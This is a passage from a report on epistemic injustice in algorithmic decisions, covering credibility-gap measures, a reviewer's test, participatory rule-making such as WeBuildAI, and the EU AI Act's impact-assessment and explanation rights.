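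He also wants critics to show that the person deserved more credibility. The philosopher Morten Byskov argues that someone can suffer this kind of injustice only if they have relevant knowledge. Airline passengers care deeply about a safe flight, but the crew do not wrong them by ignoring their views on how to fly the plane. David Coady makes a related point about groups unjustly denied an education. If they are mistaken about a question as a result, it may not be wrong to doubt their answer. Hummel thinks AI makes this issue more pressing because people build AI systems to do what humans do badly. If a properly tested score predicted addiction much better than patients or doctors could, setting aside their predictions might not wrong anyone.

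Finally, Hummel argues that much better care could in principle justify some real epistemic injustice. The argument draws an analogy with medical ethics, which usually weighs respect for a patient's choices, avoiding harm, doing good and justice, without always putting the same one first. Doctors sometimes give a treatment of proven benefit against a patient's will, and at other times they respect a dying patient's refusal of chemotherapy.

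He nevertheless concludes that NarxCare is unjust. Its scores are inaccurate, the errors fall unequally, and clinicians effectively have to use it, so the system discredits people who know something relevant. This conclusion goes further than his first requirement allows, because inaccuracy shows that patients and doctors deserved more credibility than they got, but not that prejudice was the reason. His conclusion seems to require accepting that an institution can commit the injustice by making people use a bad score.

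### Replies to the challenge

Hummel himself raises one of the best objections. People with fibromyalgia have lasting pain that standard tests do not detect. If a hospital counts only test results as evidence, these patients can never prove that it wrongly ignores them, and demanding such proof could be a further epistemic injustice. People also cannot collect evidence of a problem they have never heard of. Hummel still thinks evidence is necessary, but he wants a broader definition of it and more caution in using it.

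Fragmentation also makes it harder in practice to judge whether people have been wronged. Milano and Prunkl point out that the patients in the health-cost case did not know an algorithm was ranking them, and that scientists with access to hospital data discovered the disparity. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that no one was wronged. A philosopher who accuses a hospital can fairly be expected to have evidence, but it is unfair to expect this of a patient when the hospital holds the records. In a review, the organisation should have to produce them.

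Byskov's condition also applies to one question at a time, so it protects more people than the passenger example suggests. A passenger who cannot fly a plane may be the only person who can see smoke from an engine. Kathryn may be a poor judge of her statistical risk of overdose, but she is the best witness to her pain and probably knows why she has several doctors.

Better care does not cancel a wrong. Symons and Alvarado take an example from the television comedy *Everybody Hates Chris*, in which a teacher gives a Black pupil extra help because she assumes that he comes from a poor, broken home. When he tells her that his parents live together and own their house, she replies, "Sure you do." She is helping him, but she still disbelieves him because of a stereotype. Similarly, the quality of care is relevant to whether a hospital should keep a system, but it doesn't determine whether the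 system wronged anyone. Good care and taking patients' reports seriously will also conflict less often than Hummel's argument might suggest, since a doctor who ignores reports of pain is likely to treat it badly.

These replies leave much of the challenge unanswered. A finding of epistemic injustice needs more than a plausible story about prejudice. But it should not require proof of what officials felt when the procedure itself gives a person's account no weight, since a reviewer can see that by reading the procedure.

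### Measuring the gap in credibility

Part of the question can be put in numbers. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, define an epistemic deficit as

gap = |I* − I|

where I* is the standing a person ought to have and I is the standing they actually have. For testimonial injustice, I* is how reliable the person is and I is how much credibility others give them. For hermeneutical injustice, I* is the set of concepts available in principle and I is the part that the person can use.

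Suppose a clinic uses blood tests to check what patients say about their medicines. It also asks them to predict whether they will have problems with opioids, and checks their predictions a year later.

| | Correct statements (I*) | Statements doctors believe (I) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, patients with low scores | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Medicines, patients with high scores | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
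| Predictions, all patients | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

*An invented example.*

High-scoring patients are as truthful about their medicines as anyone else, but doctors believe them much less. Doctors trust the predictions even less, but the gap between the trust they give and the trust the predictions warrant is zero. These figures illustrate Hummel's point about warranted doubt.

A reliability of 0.60 and a credibility of 0.90 also give a gap of 0.30, but here doctors believe patients too readily, so a reviewer should record the gap's direction as well as its size. The gap can also be zero when doctors believe the right number of patients but the wrong ones. Quaresmini and colleagues add that a deficit is an epistemic injustice only when it is systematic and follows identity-based prejudice, which the formula does not detect.

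They do not say who should set I*, though they admit that a poor measure could hide the harm an audit is meant to find. Suppose the clinic counted a patient as reliable whenever the patient's account agreed with the risk score. If 60% of high-scoring patients' accounts agreed, I* would fall to 0.60 and the gap would disappear. Whoever sets I* therefore largely decides what the audit finds. The standard should come from a check that does not depend on the system, and neither the vendor nor the team under review should choose it alone.

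Quaresmini and colleagues also borrow measures of income inequality, such as the Gini index, to track how unevenly a platform spreads attention or credibility. They simulated 100 users in two equal groups that began with opposing opinions, represented as numbers between 0 and 1, and mostly listened to their own members. At each of 50 steps, users moved towards the opinions of those they listened to while keeping some attachment to their original view. Every five steps, the platform increased the influence of some users by half before rescaling the network. In one version it boosted all the members of one group, and in another a random half of the users.

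Both boosts made attention more unequal overall, and the random boost more so. But only the boost to one group greatly increased the separation between the groups. An auditor who looked only at overall inequality would have judged the random boost worse and missed the advantage for one group.

The researchers also measured inequality in users' opinions. With one group boosted, the opinion values of the top fifth of users added up to 2.67 times those of the bottom fifth, compared with 2.33 times with no boost. It is unclear how this relates to anyone's standing, because an opinion of 0.8 is not more of a good thing than an opinion of 0.2. No user in the simulation is more reliable than any other, so the simulation has no I* and does not test the gap formula.

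### A test for reviewers

A reviewer can work through five questions, beginning with one decision about one person.

1. What did the person know or try to explain, and which question did it bear on?
2. How reliable was their account on that question, compared with the system's output?
3. Did staff or the procedure give the account less weight than it deserved, or did the person lack concepts for explaining what was happening?
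4. What caused this, and does it happen regularly to the same group?
5. Does the system do enough good to justify keeping it while the organisation puts the problem right?

The first four questions establish whether there was an epistemic injustice, and the fifth helps decide what to do about it. The answers should point to one or more of these descriptions.

| Finding | Description |
|---|---|
| The output is wrong, and staff correct it once the person explains | Error |
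| One group gets less, but nobody's account or concepts played a part | Unfair distribution |
| Staff trust the output too much, whoever disagrees with it | Automation bias |
| Staff or the procedure regularly give a group's accounts less weight than they deserve, because of prejudice or a rule that shuts those accounts out | Testimonial injustice |
| People cannot explain their experience because their group had no part in making the concepts | Hermeneutical injustice |
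| The group has a suitable concept, and those in charge refuse to use it | Contributory injustice |

Automation bias and prejudice are the hardest to tell apart, but an experiment can help. A hospital could show doctors invented patient files that contain the same explanation and differ only in the patient's name and whether there is a high risk score. Suppose that doctors believe 80% of patients from each of two ethnic groups when there is no score. If a high score reduces this to 50% for both groups, automation bias is the likely explanation. If it reduces it to 50% for one group and 30% for the other, prejudice may well explain the difference. The institution could still be at fault if the results were equal. For example, if a government scores only people on benefits, they are the only people whom the scores make less trusted, even if the loss of trust is equal across ethnic groups.

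The four main cases from earlier in the report call for different judgments. The health-cost algorithm was mainly a case of unfair distribution, since it ranked patients by their healthcare costs and nobody weighed their own accounts of how ill they were. Milano and Prunkl would add that the patients could not recognise the unfairness, but the patients lacked information more than the concepts to understand it.

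Rotterdam is a plausible case of testimonial injustice, because legitimate reasons for missing an appointment could count against people. A reviewer would still have to find out whether investigators listened when people explained themselves.

In Amsterdam, the unequal rates of wrong flags were a problem of distribution. The city also overruled the Participation Council, but it had listened to the council's members and acted on some of their objections. This looks more like a disagreement than an epistemic injustice, although the pilot manager's remark about the members' emotion is a reason to look more closely.

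Robodebt is the clearest case, because the department set aside people's own reports of their earnings, many of them truthful, unless they could disprove the average it had calculated. This was testimonial injustice, if institutions can commit it. On Fricker's stricter account, a reviewer would still have to show that the department set the reports aside because of prejudice against people on benefits.

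## Giving the people affected a say over the rule

If a department wrongly dismisses what people tell it, it can apologise and refund them, but it may do the same again unless they have some power over the next rule. The table compares five kinds of power using the case of Maya, the invented claimant from the Robodebt example, who received a false debt because the system averaged her yearly pay.

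| Power | What Maya could do | What she still could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn that the department had averaged her pay | Get the debt cancelled |
| Being consulted | Warn officials before launch that averaging fails people with irregular work | Make them act on the warning |
| Contesting a decision | Have her own debt cancelled | Help people who never challenge theirs |
| Changing the rule | With other claimants, limit averaging to people with proven regular incomes | Decide whether the scheme goes ahead |
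| Stopping the project | With other claimants, block the scheme | Get a better one built in its place |

People with more power over the project do not always get help faster. An appeal might clear Maya's debt in weeks, while changing the rule could take years. But appeals correct one case at a time, and only for people who know that something is wrong and can prove it.

In *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, Naudts (2024) gives a reason to let people help set a system's rules even when the system produces good results. Naudts draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that people are dominated when they cannot help set the rules that govern their lives. On this view, a perfectly accurate benefits system could still wrong claimants if officials designed it without them. Many claimants, however, might be satisfied with correct and timely payments even if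 they had no say in the design.

### How a food charity's partners wrote its allocation rule

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, gave people direct control over part of a rule. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff chose a recipient for each donation, and on a busy day one person might place more than 100. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, so 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

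The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, so someone had to decide how much further a volunteer should drive to reach people in greater need. The researchers recruited 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors.

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food. A computer then learned a model of each person's choices by finding the weights for these factors that best matched their answers. Fifteen participants also wrote their own points system and compared it with the learned model. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own system.

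When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Almost all participants thought the weight of a person's vote should depend on their role. On average they gave staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

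In an invented example, three pantries are near, at a middle distance and far away, and the far one serves the poorest area.

| Group | Votes | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Near | Middle | Far |
| Recipient organisations and volunteers | 43 | Far | Middle | Near |
| Donors | 11 | Middle | Near | Far |

Near = (46 × 2) + (11 × 1) = 103

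Middle = (46 × 1) + (43 × 1) + (11 × 2) = 111

Far = 43 × 2 = 86

Only the donors put the middle pantry first, but it wins because everyone else finds it acceptable. Votes per person were very unequal. Three staff members shared 46 votes, about 15 each, while eight people from recipient organisations shared 24, three each.

Lee and colleagues then ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with the choices staff had made. The Gini index in the table is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all.

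| | Staff's choices | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where donations went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

*Results on past donations, from Lee and colleagues.*

In a simulation, the algorithm spread food more evenly, sent more of it to poorer areas and slightly shortened the typical trip. The simulation did not test whether volunteers would agree to drive or pantries would accept the food. Choosing recipients at random spread food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, so an even spread alone does not show that a rule is good. The researchers also did not test an algorithm designed by staff alone, and any sensible formula, applied consistently, might have done better than busy people relying on memory.

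The evidence that the charity learned something from taking part is stronger. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short trips, but some volunteers gave recipients' needs equal weight. One staff member wondered whether the charity had been hearing only from people who complained. Staff also found that they disagreed with one another about whether to favour medium-sized or larger organisations.

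The way the researchers asked also affected the answers. One manager put travel time first when choosing between two organisations at a time, but favoured poorer areas when writing a points system. She chose the model based on her paired choices because she found it more practical. A team that had used only the points system would have recorded different values for her.

The people who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally knew nothing about how the food reached them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff from pantries and shelters spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white, and the researchers planned to recruit more people from minorities next time. The researchers chose the model's factors, keeping those that came up most often in earlier interviews and had reliable data, so participants could change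 the weight of each factor but not which factors the algorithm considered.

### Who takes part in more recent projects

Government projects also commonly consult stand-ins for the people affected. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents about the child welfare score in Allegheny County, which went into use in August 2016. The county reported collecting early feedback from "key external stakeholders". These were mostly staff and institutions, including caseworkers, service providers, foundations and a family court judge. Advocacy groups also took part and may have spoken for families. But the findings of a 2019 study with affected families do not appear in the documents, even as something the county considered and rejected. The study came too late to influence the first version, but the county could have responded to it when revising the tool.

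In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), municipal staff worked with ombudsmen and civil society groups to map the Avola system, using the municipality's public register of algorithms. Ombudsmen may know about problems that never reach the development team, and they can represent residents who have no time to attend. But the mapping can lead to changes only if the person in charge of the system agrees to make them. Here that person was the product owner, who at least took part.

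*Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) describes a project in which residents gave their own views. In Amsterdam, 331 people completed a survey, and 30 older residents and representatives of youth organisations attended workshops. Between 94% and 96% of survey respondents accepted air quality sensors in public places, while most rejected facial recognition in residential areas. Participants also firmly opposed predictive systems for law enforcement. These uses were hypothetical, so there was no finished system to change, and such answers are most useful to a city that has not yet decided what to buy.

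Fontes and Jansen add that recent evaluations found participation in Amsterdam's AI policy was often fragmented and late, and served mainly to consult people or legitimise decisions. The city's Participation Council had more effect on Smart Check. The team removed age and other variables after the council objected, but the council could not stop the project. The publicly drafted constitution for Anthropic's chatbot is closer to *WeBuildAI*, because the researchers trained a model on the public's rules.

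### Equity Bias and the Dutch impact assessments

Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, wants affected people involved throughout a project. Lockwood argues that every AI system reflects somebody's knowledge and assumptions, so a team cannot make it neutral. The team should bring in more perspectives and let people challenge them, rather than try to remove bias. The framework's three stages repeat as the system changes.

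1. In "Equity Archaeology", the team works out whose knowledge the system relies on and whom it leaves out. For a tool that recommends pain treatment, it might find that most of the data came from men.
2. In "Co-Creating Meaning", affected people help define the problem and what would count as success. Survivors of domestic abuse could warn that a support tool sends people to police or shelters they cannot safely use.
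3. In "Ongoing Accountability", the team keeps checking the system against people's needs after launch. A standing community board could have the power to trigger a redesign.

The board is the most promising of these ideas because it would have more power than an advisory council. But Lockwood also says that inclusion does not mean handing over full decision-making power, so a team that adopts the framework still has to decide what the board can overrule.

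Lockwood's argument is conceptual, and Lockwood calls for tests of whether the framework works. The paper includes examples of how somemight apply the stages, but does not measure the results. One example concerns dengue fever, where earlier research found that signs of outbreaks often appeared on social media before they appeared in official reports. That is a good reason to use more kinds of data, but collecting people's posts does not give them a say over the system.

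Calling every perspective a bias also makes it harder to explain what was wrong with the penalties at St George's. Lockwood accepts that some biases are harmful and that not all knowledge is relevant everywhere, but offers no test for identifying harmful biases or relevant knowledge. A team would still need separate standards for accuracy and discrimination.

Dutch public bodies already have more detailed tools. Utrecht University worked with the city of Utrecht to develop the Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA), a set of questions for a project team to discuss, such as where data comes from, who is responsible and how the team will explain the project to the public. The Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which the Dutch interior ministry commissioned, first covers an algorithm's purpose, data and design, and how staff will use its output. It then covers which rights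 the algorithm affects, how seriously it affects them, and whether its aim justifies the effect.

Critics say that such tools overlook historical power relations. For example, a team asked about Rotterdam's fields for children and past partners could truthfully answer that household details are relevant to benefits and that it has a lawful reason to hold them. Those answers would not reveal the long history of judging single mothers that van Schie and colleagues describe. A team could add a question about what its organisation used to believe about the people it scores, and ask a client group to answer it as well.

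### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a similar assessment. Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, these organisations must describe how they will use it, whom it may affect and how it could harm those people. They must also set out who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

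This duty was to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include welfare, hiring and credit. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without assessing it under Article 27.

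The amendment also lets organisations reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment. The EU's AI Office must provide a questionnaire, including through an automated tool. This will save small organisations work, but it makes it easier for one employee to complete the Article 27 assessment alone. The article does not require organisations to consult the people affected, although the Act's introductory text encourages them to involve those people's representatives. Organisations send the results to a regulator, and public bodies must also enter a summary in an EU database.

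Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them, and they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, notes that this right covers decisions a person makes with a system's help. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law separately lets people contest a decision and ask for human review, but only if the decision was fully automated.

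The 2026 amendment did not change Article 86, which falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) still gave that date in its October 2026 update. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. The exemption for older systems may limit the article further.

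Even once both articles apply in full, they mostly give people information. Article 86 does not require an organisation to reverse a decision or reconsider its rule, and neither article lets the people affected block a project. Someone who does not know that a system was used to judge them cannot ask for an explanation. Public bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can do more, because the amended Act lets them obtain a system's documentation through the regulator. They could also compare many people's cases, which no single applicant can do.

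### Objections to involving the people affected

An organisation can use consultation to make a settled decision look democratic. Mona Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. The worry is reasonable even for a well-run project like *WeBuildAI*. Eight participants came to see the charity more favourably, some because they understood how hard its choices were. One judged the algorithm fair because he had come to trust the researchers. People who had helped with a bad rule might feel the same way.

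To guard against this, the organisation can write down what participants can change before the first meeting, and later publish each proposal and how it responded. Outsiders could then see if, for example, it accepted every suggestion about wording but refused every one about the system's purpose.

Sloane and colleagues also object that much participation is unpaid work, and that the burden is heaviest for the marginalised people many projects want to consult. Lee's team paid $10 an hour, but eight of the 23 participants dropped out after the first session or two because their schedules or jobs changed. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns of "participation fatigue" when people are consulted repeatedly and see no result. A team can reduce the burden by reading existing complaints before asking people to explain their experience again, and by paying participants as it would pay other advisers. People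 should also be free to refuse. *Power to the People?* (2022) points out that abstaining can be a form of participation, so a team should record refusals and any reasons given instead of treating silence as consent.

Members of a community also disagree with each other. One volunteer trusted the food charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food. But leaving the choice to a manager would only have hidden the disagreement. The charity's software showed staff how each group had ranked a recipient, so they could see who would be unhappy with a choice. A majority could still vote for a rule that harms a minority, and laws against discrimination must take priority over any vote. Lockwood admits that some conflicts have no acceptable compromise. Someone with authority then has to decide and explain the decision to the losing side.

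People can express a rule without being able to program it. None of the participants in *WeBuildAI* had a programming background. When the researchers tested 14 people's models on 50 new choices each, the learned models matched the person's answers about 83% of the time on average, and the handwritten points about 78%. Guessing would give 50%. But people without technical knowledge may find it harder to question the method. One participant accepted the Borda count because he did not know what the alternative would be. An adviser chosen by the participants could explain other methods.

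Managers are most likely to object to the cost. *WeBuildAI* took a year, although participants spent only about 80 hours in sessions. Paying them $50 an hour would have cost roughly $4,000, probably far less than the researchers' time. Lockwood argues that leaving people out costs more in the end, and cites the algorithm that the exam regulator Ofqual used to set grades during the Covid-19 pandemic and had to abandon after widespread protest. That failure was expensive, but we cannot tell whether consultation would have prevented it. Lockwood concedes that rich organisations may be able to afford participation when poorer ones cannot. A small team could spend its consultation budget on the rules that can hurt people most, such as the threshold for a home visit, and settle most technical details itself.

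### A record for CarCorp's cut-off of 500

People can challenge a rule more easily if they can see who chose it and why. The record below gives this information for CarCorp, which sold car buyers' details to dealers and considered treating only people with credit scores above 500 as good leads.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the rule? | A good lead is a person with a credit score above 500 |
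| Who proposed it? | Business analysts |
| Who approved it? | Unknown |
| Why did they want it? | It avoided most of the work of reconciling suppliers' different score ranges |
| What evidence supported 500? | Market analysis and, to some extent, word of mouth in the trade; the size of the effect is unknown |
| What were the alternatives? | Matching people with dealers likely to accept them, which needed more data from dealers; predicting score ranges, which needed more data cleaning |
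| Who bears the errors? | Borrowers whom a dealer would have accepted but the system rejects; dealers who pay for leads they cannot finance |
| Did borrowers have a say? | There is no record that anyone spoke for them |
| Who may challenge the rule? | Unknown |
| When does it lapse? | Unknown; CarCorp halted the project before using the rule |

*An illustration based on Passi and Barocas's account, not a CarCorp document.*

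A reviewer can start with the unknown entries. CarCorp could have let dealers and consumer groups challenge the cut-off with evidence of loans to people who scored below 500. It could also have made the rule lapse after six months, or sooner if dealers supplied enough loan decisions to make matching possible. Someone would then have had to justify the 500 cut-off again with current evidence before the company could keep using it.

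Borrowers are harder to include, because a woman with a score of 480 would never learn that CarCorp had not sent her details to anyone. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk in the EU, so a system similar to CarCorp's might too. But she would have no reason to ask for an explanation of a decision she had not heard about. CarCorp would first have to tell her about it, and could let her ask for her details to go to a dealer anyway. If dealers then accepted many of the people who asked, CarCorp would have evidence that its cut-off was too high.
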